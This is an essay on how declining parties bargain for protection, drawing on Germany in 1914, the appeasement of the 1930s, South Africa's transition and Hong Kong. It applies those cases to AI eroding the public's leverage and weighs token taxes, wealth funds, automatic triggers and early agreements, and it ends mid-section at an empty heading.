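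Germany's rivals seem to have reasoned in the same way, which is a harder problem for the preventive explanation. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Germany did fight a preventive war, but that Russian and French leaders were thinking along similar lines. In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why every great power on the continent saw 1914 as a favourable moment, and concludes that bargaining theory has trouble explaining it. In a model with two sides, if Germany's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.5, Russia's will rise from 0.4 to 0.5, so Russia should prefer to wait. Both can want war now only if they disagree about the future or fear different things. France, for instance, could worry that a stronger Russia would need it less.

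Fear of Russia therefore explains fairly well why German leaders accepted a risk in 1914 that their predecessors had refused, but less well why a crisis arose that summer or why the other powers did not do more to end it.

The Russian state collapsed in 1917, the year by which its army was supposed to be ready. Germany imposed a harsh peace on Russia in March 1918 but lost the war in the west that autumn. The emperor fled, and the victors limited the German army to 100,000 men. Mombauer notes general agreement that none of the leaders of 1914 intended such a long and destructive war. In the models, the declining party knows what losses fighting will bring, and a small difference in those losses can decide whether it fights.

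### Britain and France, 1933 to 1936

When Hitler took power in January 1933, the Treaty of Versailles still limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited a German air force. France had a much larger army and could probably have won a war quickly, but its advantage was shrinking. According to a HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Joseph Maiolo, the British government was convinced as early as 1933 that Germany was rearming aggressively.

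In May 1935 Hitler said he would respect the Locarno treaty of 1925, under which Germany had agreed to keep its troops out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. He sent troops there in March 1936 and on the same day offered his neighbours a 25-year non-aggression pact. Allied soldiers stationed in the Rhineland could enforce Germany's obligations until the last of them left in 1930, five years before the Treaty of Versailles required it. After that, France could enforce those obligations only by invading.

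Britain and France protested but did not invade when Hitler announced conscription in 1935. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 percent of Britain's tonnage. This was a kind of preventive bargaining, but the limit depended on Germany's goodwill, and Hitler renounced the agreement in 1939.

The political scientists Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. By the Rhineland crisis of 1936, they believed that Germany was already ahead and that British rearmament would reverse the balance by the end of the decade. They gave way to postpone the war until Britain was stronger.

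On this account, Britain's decline was only temporary. Suppose British ministers put their chance of winning a war at 0.8 in 1933, 0.5 in 1936 and 0.65 in 1940 (these numbers are invented). If they were certain that war was coming, they should have fought in 1933, but by 1936 waiting was the better choice. The wish to buy time therefore explains Britain's restraint in 1936 much better than its restraint in 1933 and 1934, when delay mainly helped Germany. To explain the earlier years, we need to add that ministers still hoped to avoid war, or that they could not have fought one.

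If Britain and France were buying time, they should have used it to rearm. A British committee named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" in early 1934, and British military spending more than tripled between 1933 and 1938, as we would expect from a government buying time. The explanation fits France less well. France was more exposed, but it cut its military budget in 1933 and 1934 and began large-scale rearmament only in September 1936.

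Public opinion probably limited both governments. The First World War had killed about 1.4 million French soldiers and about 750,000 British ones. In March 1936 the French government was seven weeks from an election. In Britain, many people had come to think the Treaty of Versailles unfair, and in October 1933 a Labour candidate who campaigned for disarmament won the London seat of East Fulham, where the Conservatives had held a majority of more than 14,000. But British voters were less pacifist than this suggests. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial poll of more than 11 million people, those who answered supported military action against an aggressor by nearly three to one. They had in mind joint action through the League of Nations, and might have felt differently about invading Germany for moving troops within its own borders.

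Cost was a separate obstacle, because the French army had prepared for a defensive war and had no force ready to enter the Rhineland without calling up reservists, which was expensive and alarming. It was also unclear what a victory would achieve. France had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in 1923 and left two years later without any lasting hold over Germany. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's terms, British leaders expected that any victory would have to be won again. They feared that another intervention would solve nothing and would leave behind a European order that few people regarded as legitimate.

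Misjudgement made all these obstacles look larger. According to HistoryNet, poor intelligence led Hitler's opponents to overestimate the forces he was building. In 1936 the French army counted German labour-service and party men as soldiers, and so believed it faced several times as many troops in the Rhineland as were there. Ministers who reason well from a wrong estimate may still wait when they should act, so misjudgement and buying time can both explain the same delay.

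The two explanations are harder to combine if the misjudgement was about Hitler. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, met Hitler in 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man whose word could be trusted. A leader who was only trying to gain time would not need to believe this. The letter gives one man's view two years after the Rhineland crisis, but it suggests that British leaders did not all share the outlook that Ripsman and Levy describe.

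Britain's plan to buy time and be stronger by 1940 also gave Germany a motive for preventive war, since Germany could expect to become relatively weaker. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because the rearmament of other countries would erode its lead.

War came in September 1939. France, which had also delayed, fell in six weeks in 1940, but Britain had used the delay to build the radar stations and modern fighters it needed to survive that summer.

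### South Africa, 1990 to 1996

White South Africans were about 13 percent of the population in 1990, and their share had been falling for decades. They still controlled parliament, the police and the army under apartheid, the system that denied black South Africans a vote in national elections. Sanctions, strikes and township revolts were damaging the economy, and the government expected that staying in power would require increasing repression. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and nine days later released its most famous member, Nelson Mandela, from prison. The government had not lost a war and could probably have held on for some years.

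De Klerk's National Party hoped to keep a permanent share of power. It proposed a presidency that would rotate among party leaders and an upper house where minority parties could block laws. The ANC promised equal rights but insisted on majority rule. A future majority could break any promise the ANC made, and whites would by then have given up control of the army.

The negotiators dealt with this partly by putting limits on the future majority into law before it took office. They first agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution would have to respect. The old parliament wrote these into an interim constitution in December 1993, four months before black South Africans could vote. The new parliament then drafted the final constitution, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass, and a new Constitutional Court checked the text against the principles. The court rejected the first version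 in September 1996, showing that it would apply the limits, and approved an amended version in December.

The power-sharing rules came largely from Joe Slovo, a communist leader and ANC negotiator. In 1992 he argued that the ANC could not dictate terms to an opponent it had not defeated, and that officers and officials who feared for their jobs could wreck a new government. He suggested "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire after a fixed number of years. Under the interim constitution, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportionate share of cabinet posts until 1999, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82 seats in the 1994 election, and de Klerk became a deputy president.

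This let the party take part in cabinet decisions but not block them, since the ANC had a large majority in the cabinet. The National Party left the government in mid-1996, shortly after parliament adopted a final constitution without compulsory power-sharing. The party never recovered, and what remained of it merged into the ANC in 2005.

The clauses for officials expired too, but they served their beneficiaries better. The interim constitution kept existing officials in their jobs and protected their pensions. General Georg Meiring, who had led the old army, commanded the new one until 1998. Many senior officials left over the following years with severance payments. An official ten years from retirement needs only ten years of protection and a secure pension, so a temporary guarantee can be enough for an individual even when it would be useless to a whole community. The interim constitution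 also promised an amnesty for political crimes, but in 1995 the new parliament made it conditional on full disclosure.

The property clause has lasted longest. Section 25 of the 1996 constitution prohibits arbitrary seizure and requires "just and equitable" compensation when the state expropriates property. Market value is only one of the factors courts must weigh in setting compensation, along with how the owner acquired the property. The clause also counts land reform as a public interest and gives people who lost land under racial laws after June 1913 a right to restitution or redress. Amending it requires a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces.

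In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the constitution's property clause to allow expropriation without compensation, but the amendment got 204 votes and needed 267. An ordinary law signed in January 2025 lets the state pay nothing in some cases where that would be just and equitable, which weakens the protection without changing the constitution. The clause gave the white minority security as it lost power, but it also slowed redress for everyone else. A 2017 government audit found that white owners still had 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals. Many South Africans see this as the main failure of the settlement, since much of the land had been taken from black people by force under apartheid and earlier laws.

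The voting rules only partly explain why the property clause survived. Black South Africans own property too, and foreign investors watch how the government treats it. White South Africans also kept much de facto power after 1994, because they owned most large businesses and could emigrate with their skills. Power-sharing, by contrast, protected only the parties that had lost the election, so few others had a reason to defend it. When the ANC lost its majority in 2024, it needed other parties' votes, so it formed a coalition that included the Democratic Alliance, the party most white voters support.

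The settlement avoided a full civil war, although about 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and 1994. The National Party did not get the permanent veto it had asked for, even though it controlled the army. It probably could not have got one by negotiating in the early 1980s either, because its opponent was weaker then but also had less authority to make its supporters accept a deal.

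### Hong Kong from 1984 onward

Britain governed Hong Kong as a colony and held most of it on a lease due to end in 1997. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return the whole territory to China, and China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy, with its own courts, its existing freedoms and a capitalist economy unchanged for fifty years. Residents had no seat at the negotiations because China refused to treat them as a third party, and they never voted on the result.

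Many people in Hong Kong doubted the promise. After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, as many as a million people marched in Hong Kong, and emigration rose to a peak of about 66,000 in 1992. They could also see that China was growing quickly. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent the size of the mainland's in 1997, 10 percent in 2003 and less than 3 percent in 2014. Hong Kong's leverage clearly fell, though by less than these figures suggest, because mainland companies still relied on the city to raise foreign capital.

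Britain and China registered the Joint Declaration with the United Nations, but the treaty did not provide for a court or arbitrator to settle disputes. In 1990 China put its promises into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, which named election of the chief executive by universal suffrage as an ultimate aim but set no date. The Basic Law also gave the final power of interpretation to a committee of China's own legislature, so China could decide what its promises meant. The United States offered some outside enforcement through a 1992 law that gave Hong Kong better trading terms than the mainland as long as the territory remained autonomous.

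Residents put pressure on the government in three large waves of protest.

| Year | What people protested against | What they won at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A bill against subversion and other security offences | The government withdrew the bill | Hong Kong passed a similar law in 2024 |
| 2014 | Beijing's plan to screen candidates for chief executive | Nothing | The legislature rejected the plan in 2015, and a committee of 1,200 went on choosing the chief executive |
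| 2019 | A bill to allow extradition to the mainland | The government withdrew the bill | Beijing imposed a security law in 2020 |

About half a million people, one resident in fourteen, marched in Hong Kong on 1 July 2003 against a national security bill. The government was already unpopular after a recession and a SARS outbreak, and a pro-business party withdrew its support for the bill, which left the government without a majority. The marchers stopped the bill but did not change the rules for choosing the government. In April 2004 Beijing ruled that the process of changing those rules could not start without its approval, and that there would be no universal suffrage in 2007 or 2008.

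In late 2007 Beijing said that Hong Kong residents could elect the chief executive by universal suffrage in 2017. In August 2014 it specified that voters would choose between two or three candidates, each backed by more than half of a nominating committee that Beijing's allies dominated. Protesters occupied major roads for 79 days. The government waited until they were tired and the public had lost patience, then cleared the streets. Pro-democracy legislators voted the plan down in June 2015, so residents did not get even a restricted vote.

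Organisers estimated that nearly two million people joined the largest march in Hong Kong in 2019, though the police estimate was far lower. The government suspended the extradition bill the day before that march and withdrew it in the autumn. By then the protesters also wanted universal suffrage and an inquiry into the police, and some of the protests had become violent. In November, pro-democracy candidates won well over 80 percent of the seats in elections for local councils, which had little power.

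Beijing responded on 30 June 2020 with a national security law that bypassed Hong Kong's legislature. The law set penalties of up to life in prison for offences such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces. In 2021 Beijing cut the number of directly elected legislators from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and began officially screening every candidate. The United States ended Hong Kong's special treatment in 2020, but the threat of losing it had not deterred Beijing.

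These events resemble Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the public can threaten the government in some years but not in others. The government gave way on a single bill when enough people protested, and Beijing regained the initiative once they went home. Protesters twice won a concession that could be revoked, but they never won a share in choosing the government.

Earlier pressure might have won Hong Kong better terms on paper. China's position was weakest between 1984 and 1990, when it badly needed investment, feared that money and skilled people would leave Hong Kong, and had not finished writing the Basic Law. Residents and Britain could have pressed for a fixed date for universal suffrage, which Beijing was willing to name in 2007. But a date meant little without control over who could stand. A neutral body to interpret the Basic Law would have been much more valuable, but China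 would have been far less likely to accept it.

Britain's late reforms in Hong Kong also suggest that winning more before 1997 would not have been enough. Chris Patten, the last governor, widened the electorate for the 1995 legislative election without China's agreement. China replaced the legislature elected that year with an appointed one on the day it took over.

Hong Kong's Democratic Party, the largest pro-democracy party, also tried preventive bargaining. In 2010 it held talks with Beijing's officials and accepted a reform that added five seats for which most of the electorate could vote. Other democrats accused it of selling out. The seats lasted for two elections before Beijing abolished them in 2021.

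Hong Kong kept its separate currency, low taxes and free movement of capital, which are also useful to Beijing. Residents' most valuable political protection has come from outside. In 2021 Britain opened a route to citizenship for holders of a special passport it had created for Hong Kong residents before the handover, and well over 100,000 people have used it to move to Britain. Beijing stopped recognising the passport but cannot cancel the route, although a British government could. The route protects people who can leave, but not Hong Kong's institutions.

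### Small groups and broad publics

The National Party could make a deal and carry it out, which Hong Kong's residents could not. De Klerk asked white voters in March 1992 whether they supported the negotiations, and 69 percent said yes. A few negotiators could then trade a veto and the army's cooperation for pensions and a property clause. The Hong Kong protesters of 2019 had no leaders with the authority to give up one demand to win another. They had chosen to organize this way because the courts had jailed leaders of the 2014 protests. This made the movement harder to suppress but also harder to negotiate with.

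Small groups can also act on their fears more easily, which is not always an advantage. A few dozen men in Berlin took Germany into a war that destroyed their government. A broad public would have found it much harder to start such a war, and in Britain and France voters made even a limited intervention difficult. Leaders of a small group may protect themselves before anyone else. South African officials got their pensions, while poorer white workers lost the preference in state jobs that apartheid had given them.

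South Africa and Hong Kong differed in more than organisation. The ANC needed white capital and skills, and it accepted a court that could overrule it. The Chinese Communist Party needed Hong Kong less each year and controlled the body that interpreted the Basic Law. Hong Kong's residents also never had an army to give up. Better leadership might have won them somewhat more, but the two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much.

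Four cases cannot show how often declining parties succeed, especially when each is famous for how it ended. Suppose that one declining group in ten wins protection lasting thirty years. Anyone who picks four well-known histories and makes sure to include a success will find a rate of at least one in four. Single cases are more useful for disproving general claims. South Africa disproves the claim that a declining party can never secure anything lasting from a stronger successor, and Hong Kong disproves the claim that a detailed treaty is enough.

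Zimbabwe gives a different impression from South Africa. In negotiations in London in 1979, its white minority secured 20 reserved seats in the 100-seat parliament for at least seven years, and a rule that for ten years the government would generally buy farmland only from willing sellers. The government abolished the reserved seats in 1987. In 2000, after President Robert Mugabe lost a referendum and faced a serious challenge at the next election, his supporters began occupying white-owned farms, and the state took over most of them within a few years. The seizures severely damaged the economy, because the farmers still produced a large part of the country's exports. Their economic importance did not protect them, since the harm fell mainly on the country while Mugabe stayed in office for another seventeen years.

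## Arguments that AI puts the public in the declining position

Some researchers fear that AI will make whole populations unnecessary to both the economy and the government, leaving them in a weaker position than Zimbabwe's white farmers had. They argue that rulers have treated people tolerably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI may be able to do the work, produce the revenue and do much of the fighting, so rulers could lose much less by ignoring the public.

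### Why rulers have needed people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A government that depends on taxes gains from building schools and roads because they help its citizens earn more. A technology company that needs its engineers pays them well and may offer perks such as laundry service.

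*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also points to the state's dependence on people's cooperation. Tax offices rely on most taxpayers paying without being forced, and police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. The paper suggests that this everyday dependence may protect people more than elections do.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on how democracy began and emphasises governments' need for soldiers and educated workers. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars, when governments needed large armies. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason, because countries where many civilians own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, since people can threaten a government with a general strike without owning guns. Aidt and Jensen also found signs that both revolutions abroad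 and wars widened the franchise. If rulers extended the vote because they feared the public, AI may threaten it more through better surveillance, but if they did so because they needed people as soldiers and workers, the larger threat may be automation.

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues instead that democracy lasts when the losers of an election can live with the result. This is easier if incomes are high and fairly equal, if the rich can move their wealth abroad, and if repression is expensive. The rich therefore tolerate democracy because they lose little by it, whether or not they need the voters' labour. AI could make democracy safer by raising incomes but less safe by increasing inequality. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income per person above $10,000. But the rich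 democracies in that record also depended on their people's work, so the record cannot show whether high incomes or that dependence protected them.

### Whether AI could take their place

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI may be different because it automates thinking, which is what people do best, across many occupations at once. Displaced workers may then have no more highly skilled work to move into. Drago and Laine expect office-based companies to stop hiring junior staff first and replace managers later, and they expect competition to force reluctant companies to follow. They expect physical work to last longer because robotics is less advanced than AI.

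Boix distinguishes a future in which AI replaces everyone from one in which companies still need highly educated workers. In the second, some people would keep a great deal of leverage. Engineers who run a country's data centres, for example, could do enormous damage by striking, but might have little reason to strike for people whose jobs their systems had taken.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police officers limit rulers because they can refuse orders and because a government cannot safely mistreat the population they come from. Automated weapons and surveillance weaken both limits. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace human forces entirely in the near term. Cheap autonomous weapons might also spread to groups outside the state, which would make rulers more cautious but endanger everyone else.

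In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi doubt that even human-level AI would let anyone run a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, some officials will still be able to refuse orders. But rulers will need to keep only those officials loyal, which is much easier than satisfying a whole population.

### What neglect would cost

The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. Many such states neglect their citizens, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after it.

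The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the name suggests. Resource income makes neglect possible, but other factors determine whether it happens. Drago and Laine quote a study by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo each get roughly a third of state revenue from resources, with very different results for their people.

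Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers bought support with public services because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine do not expect this to work with AI, because rulers could return to repression when the threat passed, and surveillance and armed drones might prevent a new one from forming. Norway did well because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for countries that have good institutions before AI becomes powerful. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it has never been able to do without its people.

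In the bargaining models, the amount rulers concede depends on how much a conflict would hurt them as well as on who would win it. In the first example, rulers who were certain to win still left the public up to 0.1 of the prize, because resistance would reduce their payoff by that much. If machines kept factories and offices running during a strike, resistance might reduce it by only 0.02, and the rulers would then concede at most 0.02.

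Making conflict less destructive can also give the public a reason to fight a decline it would otherwise accept. When fighting destroyed a fifth of each prize, a public that made the offers could accept a rise in its rulers' chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose that from next year automation also reduces the destruction to a twentieth. The rulers could then expect 0.57 of each prize from a fight instead of 0.48. The most the public could get by waiting falls from 10.88 to 9.17, which is less than the 9.60 it could expect from fighting now.

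### How large, fast, visible and lasting the shift would be

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026) describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about AI's effects. They generally expected unemployment of about 5 percent, and only 6 percent in 2030 and 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. But in that rapid scenario, their forecasts of the share of adults who would be working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from roughly 45 to 65 percent. They disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become, so better models alone do not settle their disagreement. If the forecasts are right, the public will still have most of its leverage as workers in 2030.

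The US labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, had already fallen before today's AI. Boix reports that it dropped from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent from the mid-1980s onwards. In research-intensive industries the share fell from 80 percent in the mid-1970s to 60 percent in 2011, but it did not change in other industries.

These figures show that technology can reduce workers' share of income, but they are weak evidence that workers have lost leverage. The labour share is a poor guide to how much damage people could do by withholding their work. Nurses earn a small part of national income, but a hospital cannot run without them. Strikes that no longer stop production would be better evidence of lost leverage.

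In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative but expect the transformation to be gradual because people and organisations change slowly. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

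A slower shift would give publics more time to bargain, but whether it is safe depends on who controls the pace. In the models of restraint, a rising party that sets its own pace can give the public something in return for waiting. Drago and Laine describe companies that automate because their competitors would otherwise outcompete them, and Kulveit and colleagues describe governments under similar pressure from rival states. If nobody can slow down, the situation is closer to the one Krainin studied, in which a patient party might have reason to resist a decline spread over forty years.

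Workers can also lose leverage before they lose their jobs. A strike loses its force once the employer could replace the strikers with AI, even if it has not yet done so. The argument of Kapoor and colleagues is reassuring here, because a company that needs three years to reorganise around AI cannot do it during a strike.

Many people seem to expect the shift but don't expect it to affect them. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62 percent of respondents thought AI would have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 percent expected an impact on their own job. Kulveit and colleagues add that economic growth could hide the loss, since people might become richer while their influence over the economy shrank. Foresight can also speed up the decline, because students and employers who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to invest in the skills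 it requires, which makes people easier to replace.

The shift might also be permanent. An oil state has some reason to develop its people's skills because its oil will run out, but Drago and Laine point out that AI will not. The public would then face the last window of the franchise model, when only a lasting concession is worth much. New technology could restore some leverage by helping people organise, but Boix finds little evidence so far that digital tools have helped opposition movements bring democracy to authoritarian states.

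### The votes people still have

People can have political power without being economically useful. Most retired people in rich democracies neither work nor serve in the army, yet governments pay for their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Retired people also have allies among workers, who have retired relatives and expect to grow old themselves. A whole population without work would have fewer such allies.

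Boix expects elections to correct much of the harm AI might do in rich democracies. Politicians may lose office if they ignore a large group of displaced workers, so they have reason to pay for retraining, redistribute income or block some uses of the technology. For this to work, Boix adds, the shock must not be too sudden or large, and politicians must answer to voters rather than donors. The second condition already looks doubtful in the United States, where the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a vicious circle in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality.

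It is uncertain how long votes keep their force once people have no other leverage, so voters have reason to use their votes while strikes and non-cooperation still back them up.

### Who the rising party is

Drago and Laine group states and companies together as "powerful actors", but a public needs to know which of them is rising. If only companies are rising, the government might hold them to a deal and would want voters' support. If only the government is rising, companies that still need customers and staff might help restrain it.

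Carvalho thinks AI matters so much to national security that the largest AI companies could become partnerships with the state. A government that depends on these companies for its defence and revenue would be a poor judge of whether they had kept their promises to the public. Carvalho also suggests that AI companies could one day withhold their services from an entire country, much as workers do in a national strike, in which case the power to stop an economy would have passed from workers to those companies.

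Kulveit and colleagues describe another possibility, in which nobody sets out to gain power. Managers, ministers and customers each hand decisions to AI because it does the job better, and people gradually lose influence over those decisions. The bargaining models fit this case badly because the public would have no single opponent who could make it an offer.

In countries without large AI companies, the public and its government may decline together. Greek voters can replace the Greek government but not the managers of an American company. Boix expects poorer countries to be hit hardest, because automation could let companies move factories back to rich countries and because poorer countries have less money to compensate people who lose out.

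### Token taxes

A protection that people win now will help them later only if someone can stop its repeal once they are weaker. Taxes on AI are an obvious candidate to test against this condition.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, often only part of a word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers study a tax under which companies would owe a percentage of these charges. It would apply only to sales to final customers by AI companies above a certain revenue. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also receive some.

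Irwin and his co-authors want governments to pass such taxes while they still have reasons to care about citizens. But in reply to the objection that taxes would discourage innovation, they suggest applying them only once AI profits or growth become transformative, which may be when those reasons are disappearing. A government could pass the law now and delay its start, but the law would have to survive for years without producing any revenue that people would fight to keep.

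Once the tax was in force, the government would have good reason to keep it, especially if it had lost wage tax revenue. But the money would go to the government, which could keep the tax and cancel the spending. A state funded by token taxes would also closely resemble one funded by oil. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that redistribution in general makes people depend on the state while the state depends less on them. The design of the token tax may help a little, because a government that taxes what final customers spend on AI has some interest in their having money to spend.

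Companies and other governments could also undermine the tax. An AI company could under-report its tokens, and Irwin and colleagues treat checking the count from outside as an unsolved problem. A business that runs AI models on its own machines might avoid the tax altogether. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Countries acting together would be harder to threaten, and they might also make it harder for any one government to drop the tax quietly.

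### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns investments for a country's people. Hall reports that OpenAI has proposed a national fund that AI companies would partly finance, and that Anthropic has suggested similar ideas. Drago and Laine report that Norway's fund, which invests its oil income, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

A fund has an advantage over a yearly transfer because the money is already there, so nobody has to win a new vote each year to tax AI companies. But governments can usually change what a fund pays out. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of its oil fund but not the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

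Boix suggests giving every person some capital at birth instead. As adults, they could spend the returns but not the capital itself. Without that restriction, people could lose their stake even if the policy were never repealed. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most people, struggling with very high inflation, quickly sold them for very little. A few insiders became extremely rich.

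Personal accounts would be harder for a government to seize than a single government fund, because they would belong to millions of named owners. The protection would be stronger if people held the same kind of shares as other investors, who might then oppose any seizure that put their own shares at risk. South Africa's property clause survived partly because people outside the white minority relied on it too. This added protection would be lost if the government could easily single out the public's shares, for instance because they carried no votes.

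Boix would introduce the scheme only after AI had left many people permanently without work. By then they might be too weak to get it, so a public that wants it should ask earlier, even if the first accounts are small.

### Automatic triggers

Hall doubts that AI companies can write a new social contract themselves. Americans got the New Deal when factory occupations and popular movements, such as Senator Huey Long's, made something more radical look possible. Hall compares the companies' proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. People who lose their jobs later are unlikely to feel bound by that offer, and will probably want more than a shorter working week and a wealth fund. They might demand bans on AI in some industries or a right for workers to refuse automation.

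The same history is a reason not to wait too long. Factory occupations worked because the owners could not run the factories without the strikers. A movement that formed after AI could do its members' jobs would lack this advantage. Hall predicts a real backlash once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and people blame AI, though he calls the number arbitrary. If he is right, most people would still have jobs when the backlash started and could strike.

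Hall instead proposes measuring AI's effects and passing commitments that take effect automatically. For example, companies might have to share profits and compensate displaced workers if unemployment reached a certain level. Nobody would have to pay if the shift never came, and the public would not need to win another vote after losing power. But a legislature could repeal the law before it took effect, when it would not yet have beneficiaries to defend it.

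A trigger can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Suppose 62 of every 100 adults are working or looking for work, and 5 percent of these are unemployed. If the number working or looking falls to 55 and unemployment rises to 6 percent, the number with jobs drops from about 59 to 52. A trigger set at a two-point rise in unemployment would not activate, because most of the people who lost work have stopped looking for it. The economists Hall cites expect something like this if AI advances rapidly, with participation falling much more than unemployment rises. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would activate in this case.

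Requiring proof that AI caused the losses would make a trigger easier to block, because the companies that would have to pay hold much of the relevant data. The companies could make their commitment more believable by putting shares into an independent trust now. The trust would give the shares to the public if the trigger was met, and return them to the companies if it was not met by a set date. A company that changed its mind would have to get its shares back from the trustees, which is harder than refusing to pay.

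### Keeping people needed

Other proposals would slow the loss of leverage itself. Bell and Korinek want governments to support AI that helps workers rather than replaces them, remove tax advantages for automation, and strengthen unions. Like the naval limits that Chadefaux describes, these measures change the balance of power, so the public would depend less on a promise about how others will use their power.

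Competition is likely to weaken legal limits on AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind others. A stopgap could still be valuable if the public used the extra years to secure more lasting protection.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

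Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a general reason to bargain early. Some deals about AI may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, just as a house can be insured only before it burns down.

Its main example concerns the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources today and has an even chance of using AI to win a decisive advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If they agreed to share, each would be guaranteed 5,000.

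The gamble is also worth about 5,000 units on average, so a side that cared only about averages would gain nothing from the deal. Forethought assumes that both sides are risk-averse and value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, since it is a hundred times the first and a hundredth of the second. Each side would therefore value the gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal offers fifty times as much.

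With these numbers, a side with probability p of winning values its gamble as much as 10,000^p guaranteed units. As one side's chance of winning rises, it demands more and leaves less for the other.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Most it would leave the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 70% | 631 | 9,369 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,690 |
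| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

The leader would accept an equal split only while its chance of winning was below about 92 percent. Waiting for better information can therefore remove the uncertainty that makes a deal attractive. But people who act early may give up things whose value they do not yet understand. Forethought suggests letting individuals trade away only a limited share of their future resources, perhaps 10 percent.

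The deal also has a commitment problem. Once one side knows it has won, it can gain another 5,000 units by breaking the deal, and damage to its reputation or trade sanctions are unlikely to outweigh that gain. Forethought considers several ways to prevent this. The two countries could grow in step, so that neither became strong enough to defy the other. They could program AI systems to punish violations automatically, or build a joint, AI-controlled military force to enforce the agreement. A shorter agreement would be easier to accept, but whichever side was stronger when it expired would dictate the next one. Forethought is unsure whether any of these would work, though it is more hopeful than not.

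A public is in a weaker position than either country. It cannot grow in step with its rulers if its decline is the problem, and it would have to trust an automated enforcer that other people had built. It also has a less than even chance of winning.

But a public could still use the uncertainty among the companies or governments that do have a chance. Suppose ten AI companies each have a one-in-ten chance of ending up with 10,000 units and will otherwise get 1. If they were as risk-averse as the two countries in the example, each would consider its chances worth about as much as a guaranteed 2.5 units. All ten would then prefer a deal that gave each of them 100 units and the public the remaining 9,000.

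Real companies would probably demand much more. An investor who owns shares in all ten profits whichever one wins, and so has little need for insurance. Founders and governments cannot diversify so easily, so they may be more willing to agree. The nine losing companies would join the public in defending the agreement, because they would want the winner to pay them, but they could help only while the winner still had something to fear from them.

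## What AI companies, voters and workers have done so far

At least one AI company has promised to share its profits if they became enormous. In March 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, created a company that could raise money from investors, and capped what those investors could earn. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

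### The profit cap

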